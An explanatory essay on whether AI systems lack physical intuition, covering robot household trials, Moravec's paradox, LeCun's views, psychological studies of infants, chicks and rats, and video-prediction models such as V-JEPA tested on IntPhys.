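# Physical Intuition in AI: Whether It Is Missing, Whether That Matters, and When the Gap Will Close

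## The claim that AI lacks physical intuition

Physical intuition is the fast, mostly wordless ability to foresee what physical things will do, to keep track of the surrounding space, and to act on both. A waiter uses it when a glass starts to slide off the tray. It has three parts, and a machine is more likely than a person to have one without the others. Intuitive physics judges and predicts events among objects, such as falling, blocking or spilling. Spatial cognition keeps track of where things are, where one is, and which routes are open. Sensorimotor skill turns perception into well-timed movement and force. Many AI researchers hold that cats and small children have physical intuition and that current AI does not.

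The claim has force because AI systems now prove theorems that mathematicians had left open for decades, yet nobody can rely on one to tidy a kitchen it has not seen before. *HomeBody* (Huh, Gu and colleagues, 2026) showed a humanoid robot clearing up an unfamiliar kitchen under the guidance of Astra, a general-purpose model from OpenAI. The robot gathered the coffee bags, threw out the spoiled cartons and fetched medicine from a drawer that was out of view. But this demonstration does not show how often the robot would fail. Building a machine that does a job once is far easier than building one that does it hundreds of times a day for years, as Hindustan Times' *Humanoid robots are coming* points out, and a greasy kitchen makes it harder still.

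Figure, a Californian maker of humanoid robots, has published a success rate for other chores in unfamiliar homes. Its robots, running a model named Helix 2.5, completed 56% of trials that involved tidying living rooms, folding towels and making beds in 30 homes, according to Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*. Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas, hace la cama* (2026) describes strict rules that gave no partial credit and counted any human intervention for safety as a failure. To pass the living-room task, a robot had to put 13 to 15 scattered toys in a basket, taking at most a minute for each. Even so, a 44% failure rate would be too high for most households.

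### From Moravec's one-year-old to LeCun's cat

The contrast is much older than today's AI. Its best-known statement is in *Mind Children*, where the Carnegie Mellon roboticist Hans Moravec (1988) wrote that computers could fairly easily reach an adult's level on intelligence tests or at checkers, but that it was "difficult or impossible to give them the skills of a one-year-old" in perception and mobility. Researchers now call the general observation that tasks hard for people are often easy for computers, and vice versa, Moravec's paradox.

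In a 1991 essay, *The Universal Robot*, Moravec dated the discovery to the early 1970s, when AI groups at MIT and Stanford attached television cameras and robot arms to their computers. Their reasoning programs already worked at the level of a first-year university student, but even the best programs for controlling the arms took hours to find and lift a few blocks, and often failed. Moravec rated the arm programs well below a six-month-old child.

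Part of the 1988 statement no longer holds. In 2026 a robot named Tiangong Ultra ran 100 metres in 8.64 seconds at the World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing, faster than Usain Bolt's record of 9.58. Fung reports the time in *Humanoid robots can sprint and box* but thinks it is only weak evidence about household robots. Unlike a running track, a shirt changes shape whenever someone picks up a corner. No robot can yet reliably do the whole laundry, from carrying the basket to ironing. The paradox now applies less to walking and running than to working in unfamiliar places and handling awkward objects.

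On 5 February 2023, Yann LeCun posted that house cats have "way more common sense and understanding of the world than any LLM", meaning any large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, led Meta's AI research for twelve years and now chairs a start-up, AMI Labs. Language Log's *LLM vs. a cat?* (2024) reproduces the post and his remarks from February 2024 comparing cats' brains with language models. A cat's brain has about 800 million neurons and some 2,000 times as many connections between them, or about 1.6 trillion. The largest language models of the time had roughly that many parameters (adjustable numbers), and LeCun asked why they were not as smart as a cat. "A cat can remember, can understand the physical world, can plan complex actions," he said, and he concluded that researchers were missing something conceptually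 big.

The arithmetic is the weak part because, as Language Log remarked, a connection between living neurons is much more complicated than a parameter. Readers of the post also objected that a cat needs most of its neurons for seeing, hearing and moving. That objection matters little here, since seeing and moving are a large part of physical intuition.

LeCun has not softened his view since. In LeCun and Manyika's *Learning Abstractions* (2026), a published conversation, he said that current AI systems "don't come close" to animals in understanding the physical world and in planning. In a lecture on 1 April 2026, he said they are "completely helpless when it comes to the physical world", according to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026). He again compared AI with a cat in a July talk in Paris, covered in The Next Web's *A four-year-old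 has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*, arguing that there are no domestic robots and that no machine can do what a ten-year-old or even a house cat can.

But the wording has broadened. The claim in 2023 was that a cat outdid "any LLM", while by 2026 the comparison was with AI systems in general, a much larger class.

### Four kinds of system

A language model learns from text by repeatedly predicting the next word, giving every word in its vocabulary a probability. Through this training it learns to converse and write code. Its input and output are words, and it has no camera or arm.

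A vision-language model, such as Astra, is a language model that also takes images or video as input. It can describe a photograph of a kitchen, but its output is text or code, so moving a robot takes an extra step. The model may write a program, specify where the gripper should go, or pick from a library of ready-made skills. Huh and colleagues gave Astra such a library, with skills for walking to a place, picking things up, putting them down and opening drawers.

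A world model predicts how a scene will change. In LeCun's definition, it takes the current state of the world and an imagined action, and predicts the state that would follow. A machine with a good world model could plan by predicting the results of different actions before taking any of them. Other world models predict what happens next without taking an action as input.

A vision-language-action model is a vision-language model further trained to output robot movements. Understanding Robots' *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* traces the type to 2023, when Google researchers trained an existing model on 130,000 robot demonstrations. The resulting model took an instruction and a camera image and produced a string of numbers for the gripper's position and rotation. These models have to be small because a moving robot needs its next commands quickly. One from the start-up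 Physical Intelligence has 3.3 billion parameters and takes 73 milliseconds to produce one second of movement. Astra probably has trillions of parameters, and it pauses for seconds at a time before it moves.

Roboticists also use a broader word, policy, for any learned rule that maps what a robot senses to what it does next. Figure trained one such policy, Helix 2.5, from scratch on data about human behaviour instead of starting from a vision-language model, according to Infobae's account of the Helix test.

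### The argument in four premises

Behind the cat comparison stands an argument with four premises:

1. Animals and small children foresee what physical things will do, and act on it.
2. Current AI cannot do this, or does it much worse.
3. Something important depends on this ability.
4. Present methods will not supply it soon.

If all four hold, AI will lack something important until researchers find new methods. Hardly anyone disputes that animals and children have the ability. LeCun's example is an infant in a high chair who drops one toy after another, watches each of them fall, and is then fascinated by a helium balloon because it rises. People disagree about whether AI has the ability too, whether it matters, and how soon AI will gain it.

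World-model researchers agree that current AI lacks physical intuition and that this matters a great deal. LeCun argues that a system that can't predict the consequences of its actions has no good way of choosing them and might be dangerous, and he applies this argument to the software agents that AI companies now sell. He also thinks that language models will never acquire physical intuition. When Gamble asked him in *AI for the Real World* whether today's models would lead to human-level intelligence, he answered "Absolutely no." These researchers are more optimistic about their own methods. LeCun's company, AMI Labs, has raised more than $1 billion to build world models, and the Stanford researcher Fei-Fei Li founded World Labs on the related idea that machines need to model three-dimensional space. Both founders say that AI is missing what their own companies make, which doesn't make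 them wrong but is a reason to assess the evidence separately from their pitch.

The companies that train robots on physical data also accept that the ability is missing, or at least badly incomplete, but they believe present methods will supply it. Physical Intelligence's *π0.5* (2025) identified generalisation as the biggest challenge in robotics, ahead of agility and dexterity. Generalisation here means getting even a simple task right in a new setting or with new objects. These companies propose more data as the remedy. Figure's *Helix 02 Living Room Tidy* looks forward to a model that gains abilities "simply by seeing more examples of the world".

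Figure has since supported this view with a controlled comparison. It trained two policies with the same architecture on the same task data, but pretrained only one of them on its dataset of human behaviour. In unfamiliar homes, the pretrained policy succeeded in 56% of trials and the other in 9%. This is good evidence that broad data about human behaviour helps a robot in places it has never been. The comparison doesn't show how much more data it would take to eliminate the remaining 44% of failures, or whether more data alone would be enough.

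A third camp expects general-purpose language models, now with vision, to acquire physical intuition along with their other abilities. Its members think present methods are sufficient, and since the release of Astra in September 2026 some have begun to doubt that current AI lacks physical intuition at all. OpenAI has moved towards this camp. In November 2026 it dissolved its separate robotics team and put the researchers into its main research group, according to Infobae's *OpenAI disolvió su equipo de robótica* (2026). At the start of the year the company's researchers had thought that Sora, its video generator, was the best route to robots, but they changed their minds because of Astra. In an Nvidia study, an agent built on Astra succeeded in 74.8% of simulated object-handling trials, against 51% for the best specialised robot model in the ranking.

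The reorganisation is weaker evidence of conviction than it looks, because OpenAI was also cutting costs and had dropped Sora to free computing power. Roboticists outside OpenAI are split. Guanya Shi of Carnegie Mellon read the decision as a sign that OpenAI no longer regards robotics as a special problem. But he still sees a place for small models that run on the robot itself, since the large ones are slow and need a constant connection to a remote server. Pete Florence, a co-founder of the robot-learning company Generalist, said it was unclear whether any current model would dominate robotics in the long run.

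Others think physical intuition is unnecessary, at least for AI that isn't used in robots. Fewer people argue for this view than for the others, and their case rests mostly on what language models already do without ever touching an object. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman tackles AI's missing link*, presents world models as the next great step but concedes that the lack of them barely affects summarising documents, drafting messages or generating code, the uses that dominate business today. LeCun agrees that language models are useful and have a market, but he disagrees with this camp about how far such work can go without an underlying model of the world.

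### Which AI?

People disagree partly because "AI" covers chatbots, video models and robot policies, and the answer may differ for each. In the Paris talk where he brought up the cat, for example, LeCun said that AMI's video models already detect when something impossible happens on screen. If he is right, those models have some intuitive physics. They still have no sensorimotor skill, because they don't move anything.

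Astra is uneven in a different way. Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* examines its results on RoboDojo, a set of 42 simulated robot tasks. Astra did very well on tasks that needed some book learning, such as arranging number tiles to form the largest possible number, and struggled on those that needed precision, such as inserting tubes into a rack. The strongest specialised models showed the opposite pattern. Astra briefly had the highest average score, but a couple more precision tasks might have put another model first.

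A test that the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis published in November 2026 shows even more clearly that AI models can have some parts of physical intuition and lack others. Nine models wrote code to steer a simulated humanoid, while a separate controller kept it balanced. Laurente-Ticong reports in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* that all nine earned full marks for finding their way through a warehouse without moving the packages, which suggests respectable spatial cognition, at least in that setting. But they were very poor at handling objects. None of them got a single item of laundry into the washing machine, and in 90 dishwasher trials they placed five dishes in the rack.

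Speed also matters, because physical intuition is fast by definition. In August 2026 Generalist gave its GEN-1.5 model the task of placing a block in a bowl covered with a sheet of paper. The robot removed the paper first, without being told to. A day later the independent evaluator Robocurve found that Opus 5, a general-purpose model from Anthropic, could do the same task by controlling a robot directly, but it took seven minutes, while a specialised model needs about seven seconds. Both models completed the task, but seven minutes of step-by-step deliberation is a different ability from a cat's physical intuition and is too slow to catch a glass.

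However, some of the slowness comes from the robot's controls. Robocurve had Astra stand three bottles upright with physical robot arms, first with its original controls and then with new software that let it adjust the speed and send several commands at once. With the same model in both runs, successes rose from five out of ten to ten out of ten and the median time fell from 16.6 minutes to 4, Laurente-Ticong reports.

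## Physical intuition in people and animals

Comparing AI with a cat or a small child requires knowing what animals and children can do. Psychologists have studied this for decades, mostly in babies, university students, rats and newly hatched chicks. Their results support the first premise of the argument, that people and animals can predict how physical things will behave. But people's predictions are wrong surprisingly often, and one of the most famous animal experiments has replicated poorly.

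### Catching a ball and drawing its path

Physical intuition is different from knowing physics. Calculating the angle at which a leaning ladder will slip takes training in mechanics and a few minutes with a pencil, but someone who never went to school can grab the ladder as it starts to slip. Physical intuition is also different from the hunches of trained physicists, who may sense that a result is wrong before checking the algebra. Those hunches come from years of working with equations and often concern things nobody has seen or touched, such as electrons. Language models are trained on physics textbooks, so a good mark in a physics exam is little evidence that they have physical intuition.

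*Can Vision Language Models Learn Intuitive Physics from Interaction?* (Schulze Buschoff, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) lists four standard components of intuitive physics. These are the expectations that objects still exist when out of sight (object permanence), move along unbroken paths (continuity), don't pass through each other (solidity), and fall unless something holds them up (support).

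*Does Spatial Cognition Emerge in Frontier Models?* (Ramakrishnan, Wijmans and colleagues, 2025) divides spatial cognition into two scales. At the scale of a building or a forest, it includes judging distances and directions, retracing a route and finding a new one, all of which many animals can do. At the scale of a single object, it includes abilities such as imagining how a shape would look if it were rotated, which researchers have studied only in humans.

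Sensorimotor skill depends on prediction too. The brain predicts how a command to the muscles will move the body and whatever the hand is holding, compares the prediction with sensory feedback, and corrects the movement. *Intuitive physics as probabilistic inference*, by Smith, Hamrick and colleagues, reviews the evidence for this and also describes brain areas that respond strongly when people watch or predict physical events. These areas lie in regions that help to plan movements and use tools, so intuitive physics and sensorimotor skill are closely related. Intuitive physics also overlaps with spatial cognition, but *When it all falls down* concludes that it is more than spatial cognition and working memory applied to physical events.

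How well people make the same physical prediction can depend on the task. In *Different Physical Intuitions Exist Between Tasks, Not Domains*, Smith, Battaglia and Vul showed students a ball swinging on a cord on a computer screen. A knife cut the cord and the ball flew off, hidden from view. In one task the students moved a bucket to catch the ball, and in another they chose when to cut the cord so that the ball would land in a fixed bucket. Afterwards they drew on paper the path the ball would take from each of four pendulums.

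All three tasks involve the same physics, but the students seemed to understand it only in the first two. Of the 32 whose results counted, 24 caught and released the ball in a way that best fitted Newton's laws plus some uncertainty. Only seven drew roughly correct paths. Many drew straight lines at an angle, and others drew the ball dropping straight down or flying outwards along the line of the cord. The eight students whose catching best fitted a wrong rule didn't draw the paths that their rule implied, so they weren't applying one mistaken belief to all three tasks.

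Each student drew only four diagrams, compared with 240 catches and 240 releases, so the drawing data are limited. The diagrams also showed no movement, which might have made the task harder. However, in a second experiment with 67 students, seeing the pendulum swing before drawing gave people a better idea of the ball's speed but did not improve the physics they used. The difference seems to come from the task, since people predict well when they have to act on the prediction but badly when they have to draw it.

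### What babies expect

A four-month-old can't say what will happen to a toy, so psychologists measure how long the baby looks. In a violation-of-expectation test, the baby sees a possible event and an impossible one. If babies look longer at the impossible event, researchers infer that it surprised them. Elizabeth Spelke of Harvard and Renée Baillargeon of the University of Illinois used such tests to establish much of what psychologists know about infants' intuitive physics.

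The obvious risk is that babies look longer at something merely because it is prettier or busier. A good design cancels such preferences out. *Intuitive physics learning in a deep-learning model inspired by developmental psychology*, which adapts a classic infant experiment for AI, uses four films of a falling plank:

| | Plank ends propped up | Plank ends flat on the floor |
|---|---|---|
| An object stands in the way | Possible | Impossible: the object has vanished |
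| The floor is empty | Impossible: an object has appeared | Possible |

Each ending is possible in one film and impossible in another. A baby who likes flat planks will look longer at both films in the right-hand column, so that preference cancels out when researchers compare the two impossible films with the two possible ones. Any remaining difference in looking time is a reaction to the combination of beginning and ending.

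Using tests like this, psychologists have worked out a rough timetable. Babies as young as three months have some awareness that an unsupported object should fall, according to *Object geometry serves humans' intuitive physics of stability*. By about five months they expect hidden objects to go on existing and liquids to behave differently from solids. By about six months, according to *Human's Intuitive Mental Models as a Source of Realistic Artificial Intelligence*, they have separate expectations for rigid objects, soft objects and liquids. Before their first birthday they understand that an object that squashes a pillow is heavier than one that doesn't.

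Spelke's explanation is that babies start with core knowledge, a small set of expectations about objects on which later learning builds. *Primary Cognitive Categories Are Determined by Their Invariances* gives her list: objects move on continuous paths, don't pass through obstacles, fall if nothing supports them, and don't abruptly change their motion. People and animals are exceptions to the last one, since they can change direction on their own.

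It is unclear how much a longer look shows. Jean Piaget, the Swiss psychologist who began the study of object permanence, concluded that it doesn't develop until eight or nine months, because younger babies fail to search for a hidden toy. Researchers have replicated that failure many times. One way to reconcile it with the looking results is that the younger baby knows where the toy is but can't yet organise a search, and simpler reaching tasks do reveal object permanence earlier. Another is that the baby has an expectation strong enough to make it look longer but too weak to make it search. Looking time can't distinguish between these explanations. It also can't show whether the baby predicted the right outcome beforehand, as physical intuition requires, or only found the wrong one odd afterwards.

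Babies of four and a half months normally react when an object stays up without support. *The development of support intuitions and object causality in juvenile Eurasian jays* describes a study in which babies no longer treated this as unusual after researchers had shown them that a hidden hand was holding the object. This suggests that babies react to more than an unfamiliar picture, because the picture was as strange as before and only the explanation had changed. It also means that experience can change what a baby expects within minutes.

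That makes it hard to say where the expectations come from. A three-month-old has already spent hundreds of hours watching things move. *Origins of Knowledge* points out that the infant results fit very early learning just as well as innate knowledge. To separate the two, researchers would have to control everything a newborn sees, which they can't do with human babies.

### Hidden objects in a chick's first week

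A chick can walk soon after hatching. It treats the first conspicuous object it sees as its mother and tries to stay near it. Researchers can therefore raise a chick with a single object, hide the object, and see where the chick goes.

Chiandetti and Vallortigara (2011), in *Intuitive physical reasoning about occluded objects by inexperienced chicks*, gave chicks a choice between two screens that differed in height, width or slant, only one of which could have hidden a particular object. The chicks consistently chose that screen, even if they had never been able to touch or peck the object. They behaved as if the object kept its size while hidden and needed room to stand.

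Wood, Ullman and colleagues (2024), in *Object permanence in newborn chicks is robust against opposing evidence*, controlled the chicks' experience more tightly. They hatched eight chicks in darkness and raised each one in a chamber whose walls displayed a virtual room. For the first four days, the room contained one moving object and nothing that could hide it. In the easier of the two tests that followed, the object moved behind one of two screens. In the harder test, a screen slid in front of the object and carried it to one side, so the chick had to infer the object's position from the screen's movement. Each chick completed more than 700 trials. In the first minute after the object disappeared, all eight chicks spent more time by the correct screen in the easier test, and seven did so in the harder one. By the second minute, the preference was weak.

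A second experiment raised chicks in a world where object permanence was false. Each of the thousands of times the object went behind one screen, it came out from behind the other. This rule was as regular as the natural one, so a chick that learned only from what it saw should have gone to the opposite screen. But all four chicks went to the screen the object had gone behind, as did the four raised in a normal world.

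The second experiment is small, with four chicks per group, although the large number of trials per chick partly makes up for that. A simpler explanation could also account for the result, because a chick that just heads for the last place it saw the object would behave in exactly this way, without any idea that the object still exists. The sliding screen in the first experiment is better evidence against that explanation, because the object was last visible in the middle of the room and the chicks didn't go there.

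Experience still matters. Wood and colleagues note that chicks develop poorer object permanence if they grow up watching an object that visibly jumps from place to place. Chicks seem to start with a strong tendency to treat objects as lasting things, which ordinary visual experience then supports. A later section discusses whether evolution also explains the gap between animals and AI.

### Tolman's rats

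The best-known evidence for spatial cognition in animals is much weaker. In 1946 the psychologist Edward Tolman and two colleagues trained rats to reach food by a long route with several right-angled turns. They then blocked that route and offered the rats a fan of 18 new paths, one of which led almost straight to where the food had been. Of the 53 rats that chose a path, 19 (36%) took the short cut, against about 8% expected by chance. Tolman concluded that the rats had learned something like a map of the area, not just a series of turns. This idea of a cognitive map has been central to the study of navigation ever since.

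*Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on* (Duvelle and Grieves, 2026) reviews every published attempt to repeat the experiment. Including the original, it covers 13 studies containing 47 experiments. Animals or people took the short cut more often than chance in only 17% of the experiments, preferred the paths next to the one they had trained on in 32%, and had no preference in 26%. The original also had some odd features. A lamp stood behind the food, the researchers left the six leftmost paths out of the results, and the average rat took nearly three and a half minutes to decide, which is a long time if it had a map in its head.

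For a long time, the favourite explanation was that the rats had simply walked towards the lamp. But when later researchers moved the lamp, rats almost never followed it. Only people, who were tested in virtual versions of the maze, did so.

None of this means that rats have no sense of where they are. In one of the repeats, researchers recorded brain cells that track which way a rat is facing. These stayed accurate to within a degree on average between training and test, yet the four rats took the short cut first in only one of 16 sessions. Human volunteers could point to the goal and draw reasonable plans of the maze whether or not they had chosen the short cut. An animal may know where the food is and still try the path beside the familiar one, which is a reasonable choice when the maze has just changed. So neither taking the short cut nor missing it is good evidence about spatial cognition.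 That is awkward for AI research, because Ramakrishnan and colleagues, citing Tolman, treat finding short cuts as a key sign of a cognitive map in a set of tests that compares AI models with animals.

### Running the scene forward

*Simulation as an engine of physical scene understanding* (Battaglia, Hamrick and Tenenbaum, 2013) gives the most influential account of how people foresee physical events, if they do. It proposes that the brain contains an "intuitive physics engine", something like the physics software in a video game, which simulates how objects move in small time steps using roughly correct rules. Unlike a game's software, this engine has to work without exact information about where everything is.

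Suppose someone looks at a stack of blocks and wonders whether it will fall. The theory breaks the judgement into four steps:

1. The person forms an estimate of where each block is. Because vision is imprecise, this is a range of possible positions and not a single one.
2. The brain picks one arrangement from that range, possibly adds a small nudge such as a draught, and runs the scene forward to see what falls.
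3. It does the same again with a slightly different arrangement, several times over.
4. It averages the results. If most of the blocks fall in most of the runs, the stack looks unstable.

Suppose a block hangs over the edge of a table with its centre of mass 1 cm inside the edge, so that it stays put. A person's estimate of its position has a normally distributed random error with a standard deviation of 2 cm. The block topples in any simulated run where the error shifts it outwards by more than 1 cm, or half a standard deviation, which happens about 31% of the time. The person will feel that the block is probably safe but not certainly so. If the centre of mass were 4 cm inside the edge, the block would topple in only about 2% of runs and would look secure.

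The same arithmetic explains how someone can have the right physics and still give the wrong answer. Suppose a structure stays up only if three such overhangs all hold, and the errors are independent. Each overhang holds in 69% of runs, so all three hold in 0.69 × 0.69 × 0.69, or about 33%, of runs. A person who judged the structure by simulation would expect it to fall, even though it is stable.

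Battaglia and colleagues found an illusion of this kind. They showed 13 people 60 towers of ten blocks each and asked them to rate, from 1 to 7, whether each tower would fall. One tower stood, but it was so delicately balanced that almost any small shift would have brought it down. People rated it among the least stable. Across the 60 towers, their average ratings correlated at 0.92 with the noisy simulation but only 0.64 with what would really have happened. When the researchers converted the ratings to yes or no, people were right 66% of the time, compared with about half for guessing.

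The researchers had adjusted the amount of noise to fit these ratings, so the first correlation alone isn't decisive. The same settings also worked on other questions, which is better evidence. When ten people judged which way a tower would fall, their average answer was within 45 degrees of the simulation's for 89% of the towers. In the hardest test, people imagined someone bumping a table and judged whether more red or yellow blocks would land on the floor. The correlation between their judgments and the model's was 0.89, and it fell to 0.68 when the model ignored obstacles on the table. Formulas based on visible features such as a tower's height did consistently worse.

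People seem to run very few simulations. Battaglia and colleagues estimated three to seven per judgement, based on how much each person's answers varied. If a person ran five, the overhanging block above would topple in none of them about 16% of the time and in most of them about 17% of the time. The same person could therefore judge it perfectly safe on one occasion and likely to fall on another.

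A rival explanation is that people remember similar cases. This works well for simple events. Smith, Hamrick and colleagues describe a model that used only 50 remembered collisions to match human judgements of which of two colliding objects was heavier. But ten blocks can be stacked in far too many ways for anyone to have seen most of them, and people still make judgements about new stacks.

### Mistakes that noise can't explain

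According to the simulation theory, people understand physics well but perceive scenes imprecisely. Older research suggests that they misunderstand the physics itself. Around 1980, the psychologist Michael McCloskey and his colleagues asked people where a ball would go after rolling out of a curved tube. It goes straight, because nothing is pushing it sideways any more, but many people thought it would keep curving. Imprecise perception can't explain that answer, since a small error in the ball's perceived position wouldn't make its path bend.

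Defenders of the simulation theory reply that such studies test deliberate reasoning rather than simulation, because they mostly use diagrams or ask for explanations. Smith, Hamrick and colleagues suggest that a separate mental system handles those tasks. The pendulum experiment supports this reply, because the same people who drew wrong paths could catch the ball. Battaglia and colleagues add that even in the early studies most people usually gave the right answer. *Invariant representations in abstract concept grounding* goes further and describes people's predictions as nearly optimal for most purposes.

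The three experiments in *Limits on simulation approaches in intuitive physics* (Ludwin-Peery, Bramley and colleagues, 2021) are harder to dismiss. They also used simple physical predictions, and the errors conflict with the basic idea that people predict by running a scene forward. People routinely lost track of which object was which. They often put physical events in the wrong order, although a simulation has to produce events in the order they happen. And they rated two events together as more likely than one of those events alone.

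The last mistake is the most damaging. Suppose someone simulates a scene ten times and a ball hits a wall in six of the runs. The runs in which it hits the wall and then knocks over a cup must be among those six. Even if the simulation is noisy or its physics is wrong, counting runs can't make the combination more likely than hitting the wall alone. Many of Ludwin-Peery and colleagues' participants judged the combination more likely, so they must have reached that answer in some other way.

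In *Physics Engines as Cognitive Models of Intuitive Physical Reasoning*, Davis, Marcus and colleagues (2021) argue more broadly against the idea that human physical reasoning consists largely of running a physics engine in the head. In *Reconstructing mental representations of block towers*, Uddenberg, Kwak and Scholl (2026) report that people's memories of towers they have just seen are biased towards physical stability.

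### Simulation for short events, rules for long ones

A reasonable compromise is that people simulate when it is easy and otherwise use a rule of thumb. Battaglia and colleagues themselves suggested that people may fall back on rules when a simulation would take too much time and precision. Li, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *A simulation-heuristics dual-process model for intuitive physics*, tried to find the point where people switch.

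Li and colleagues showed 42 students pictures of upright cups containing marbles and asked how far each cup would have to tilt before a marble fell out. The 54 pictures varied the shape of the cup, how full it was, and the size and shape of the marbles. When a small tilt was enough, both the students and a noisy simulation overestimated the angle. When the cup needed a large tilt, the students underestimated it, but the simulation didn't. A simple rule that added up four visible features, such as marble size and filling height, also underestimated the angle for those cups. Li and colleagues therefore proposed that people simulate up to some time limit and use the rule beyond it.

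The combined model fits people better than either half does. Some of that advantage is automatic, because the researchers chose the switching point to fit the data. They also measured simulation time indirectly, by the angle through which the cup had to turn. But the opposite errors at small and large angles are hard to explain if people use only one method. There is also independent evidence that simulation takes mental effort. Li and colleagues cite a finding by Balaban and Ullman that people can follow only one moving object at a time in their imagination.

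Other researchers describe the choice as a trade-off. For a given task, a person picks the strategy with the highest expected value of usefulness minus mental effort. Wang, Bigelow and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating Simulation and Chain-of-thought Reasoning in Multimodal-Language Models For Physical Reasoning*, write this as maximising E[U(S,T) − C(S,T)] over strategies S for task T, where U is usefulness and C is mental effort, and apply the idea to an AI system. On this view, a cook briefly simulates a leaning pile of plates but relies on knowing that milk boils over instead of trying to simulate every drop in the pan.

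Nobody has settled how much of intuitive physics is simulation. *A dedicated mental resource for intuitive physics* presents evidence that people have a specific mental resource for physical prediction, but leaves open whether it works by simulation or by a set of rules general enough to apply across many situations. The answer matters less for judging AI than it may seem, because a machine could predict physical events well by either method or by one that no brain uses.

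The human errors matter more, because they mean that "human level" and "correct" are different standards. An AI system that judged the block towers correctly every time would be far better than people, who were right 66% of the time, but it would be a poor model of how they think. A system that reproduced human ratings would wrongly expect the delicately balanced tower to fall. Psychologists may want the system that reproduces human ratings, but anyone building a robot to stack crates should want the accurate one.

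The choice of task also changes how high the human standard is. People are bad at drawing the path of a ball, so an AI system that draws it better than most students might still be very bad at getting a bucket under the ball in time.

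## Models that learn physics by predicting video

Babies learn a lot by watching, and some AI systems train in a loosely similar way. Researchers hide part of a video, have the model predict the missing part, and adjust the model according to its error. They don't label the objects or supply laws of motion. If the training works, the model learns that dropped cups fall and that a ball that rolls behind a sofa usually comes out the other side.

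### Predicting pixels or predicting a representation

The obvious way to learn from video is to predict pixels, the coloured dots that make up each frame. VideoMAEv2, which researchers often use for comparison, learns by filling in masked pixels. But most pixels have little to do with what happens next. In a film of a ball rolling across a lawn, the grass fills far more of the picture than the ball does. No model can predict how each blade will move in the wind, yet training still penalises a pixel model for getting it wrong.

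The alternative is to predict an abstract representation of the hidden part, which is a list of numbers that a neural network computes from the video. The representation might capture the ball's position and speed while leaving out the grass, although the network has to learn what to keep. LeCun proposed this design, called a joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. His former team at Meta built V-JEPA, the version for video.

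Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, describe its three parts. An encoder turns the visible part of a video into a representation. A predictor uses this to predict the representation of the hidden part. A second encoder, called the target encoder, processes the full video and so provides the actual representation of the hidden part. The loss, which is the quantity that training reduces, is the distance between the two:

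loss = ‖predictor(encoder(visible part)) − target encoder(hidden part)‖₁

The bars and the small 1 stand for the sum of the differences between numbers in the same position, ignoring their signs. Real representations are much longer, but if the predicted one were (2, 5, 1) and the actual one (2, 3, 2), the loss would be 0 + 2 + 1 = 3.

This set-up has an easy way to cheat. If both encoders produced the same numbers for every video, the prediction would always be right and the model would have learned nothing. To discourage this, V-JEPA's training never adjusts the target encoder directly. Each parameter of the target encoder is a slowly moving average of the matching parameter in the main encoder:

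new target = α × old target + (1 − α) × current encoder

When α is 0.999, for example, the target encoder moves a thousandth of the way towards the main encoder at each step, so the predictor has a fairly steady target.

### Prediction error as surprise

Researchers can give a trained V-JEPA violation-of-expectation tests like those psychologists give to babies. They feed it the first frames of a clip, compute its prediction for the rest, and measure the distance between that prediction and the representation of what actually follows. They call this distance surprise. Each possible clip is matched with an impossible one, and the model passes if surprise is higher for the impossible clip.

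Garrido and colleagues tried this on three existing sets of clips, none of which V-JEPA had been trained on. On IntPhys, which uses simple computer-generated scenes, V-JEPA picked out the impossible clip in 98% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. It scored 66% on GRASP and 62% on InfLevel-lab. Untrained copies of the network did little better than chance, so the ability came from training on video. VideoMAEv2, which predicts pixels, barely beat the untrained networks.

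A version of V-JEPA trained on only 128 hours of instructional videos still scored above 70% on every property tested in IntPhys. Garrido and colleagues concluded that a system doesn't need the built-in core knowledge that Spelke attributes to babies. Their conclusion is fair as a claim about what learning can achieve, but weaker as a claim about babies. Training ran through the equivalent of 30 years of video regardless of the dataset's size, so this model saw the same 128 hours about 2,000 times.

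V-JEPA also had weaknesses that the 98% does not reflect. It did well when an object vanished or changed shape, but was close to chance on solidity and collisions, which depend on how objects affect each other. It could process only three or four seconds of video at a time. For every model and property, the researchers reported the score at whichever length of opening footage worked best, so the results show what each model can do under favourable conditions.

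### A harder test

Several of the same Meta researchers then built a test that their own models failed. *IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) uses the four-film design of the falling-plank experiment, which cancels out simple preferences. In one set, a silver ball rolls down a path that is either clear or blocked by bricks, and it either continues straight or changes course.

The new clips are also much more realistic, with shadows, cluttered backgrounds and sometimes a moving camera. In every clip, something is out of view for a while. The clips cover permanence, solidity, continuity and immutability (the principle that objects keep their shape and structure). Human scores come from a majority vote of three people per clip. The models' overall scores are the best from several runs.

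| | IntPhys | IntPhys 2, main set | IntPhys 2, held-out set |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 98.3% | 53.8% | 54.7% |
| V-JEPA 2 | 87.2% | 57.5% | 56.4% |
| Cosmos-4B (Nvidia) | 85.4% | 49.4% | 48.8% |
| VideoMAEv2 | 59.4% | 53.8% | 53.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (Google) | 56.4% | 55.6% | 56.1% |
| People | – | 96.4% | 92.4% |

V-JEPA scored nearly perfectly on the old test but close to chance on the new one. Its successor, V-JEPA 2, did a little better on the new test and worse on the old one. Cosmos's score of 85% on the original IntPhys complicates the case for abstract representations, because Cosmos predicts a compressed code designed for reconstructing the picture, which is closer to predicting pixels.

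The best newer result comes from *GEOPHYS* (Internò, Pondaven and colleagues, 2026), which used four networks trained only on still images. Each network turns every frame into a list of numbers, so a video becomes a path through the space of such lists. Smooth events tend to give smooth paths, while an object that vanishes tends to put a kink in the path. *GEOPHYS* measured these kinks and classified the clip with the rougher path as impossible. Single networks scored 59% to 62% on the main set of IntPhys 2, ahead of V-JEPA 2. A majority vote of the four reached 77.5%, and using the most confident network's answer reached 93.3%, close to the human score.

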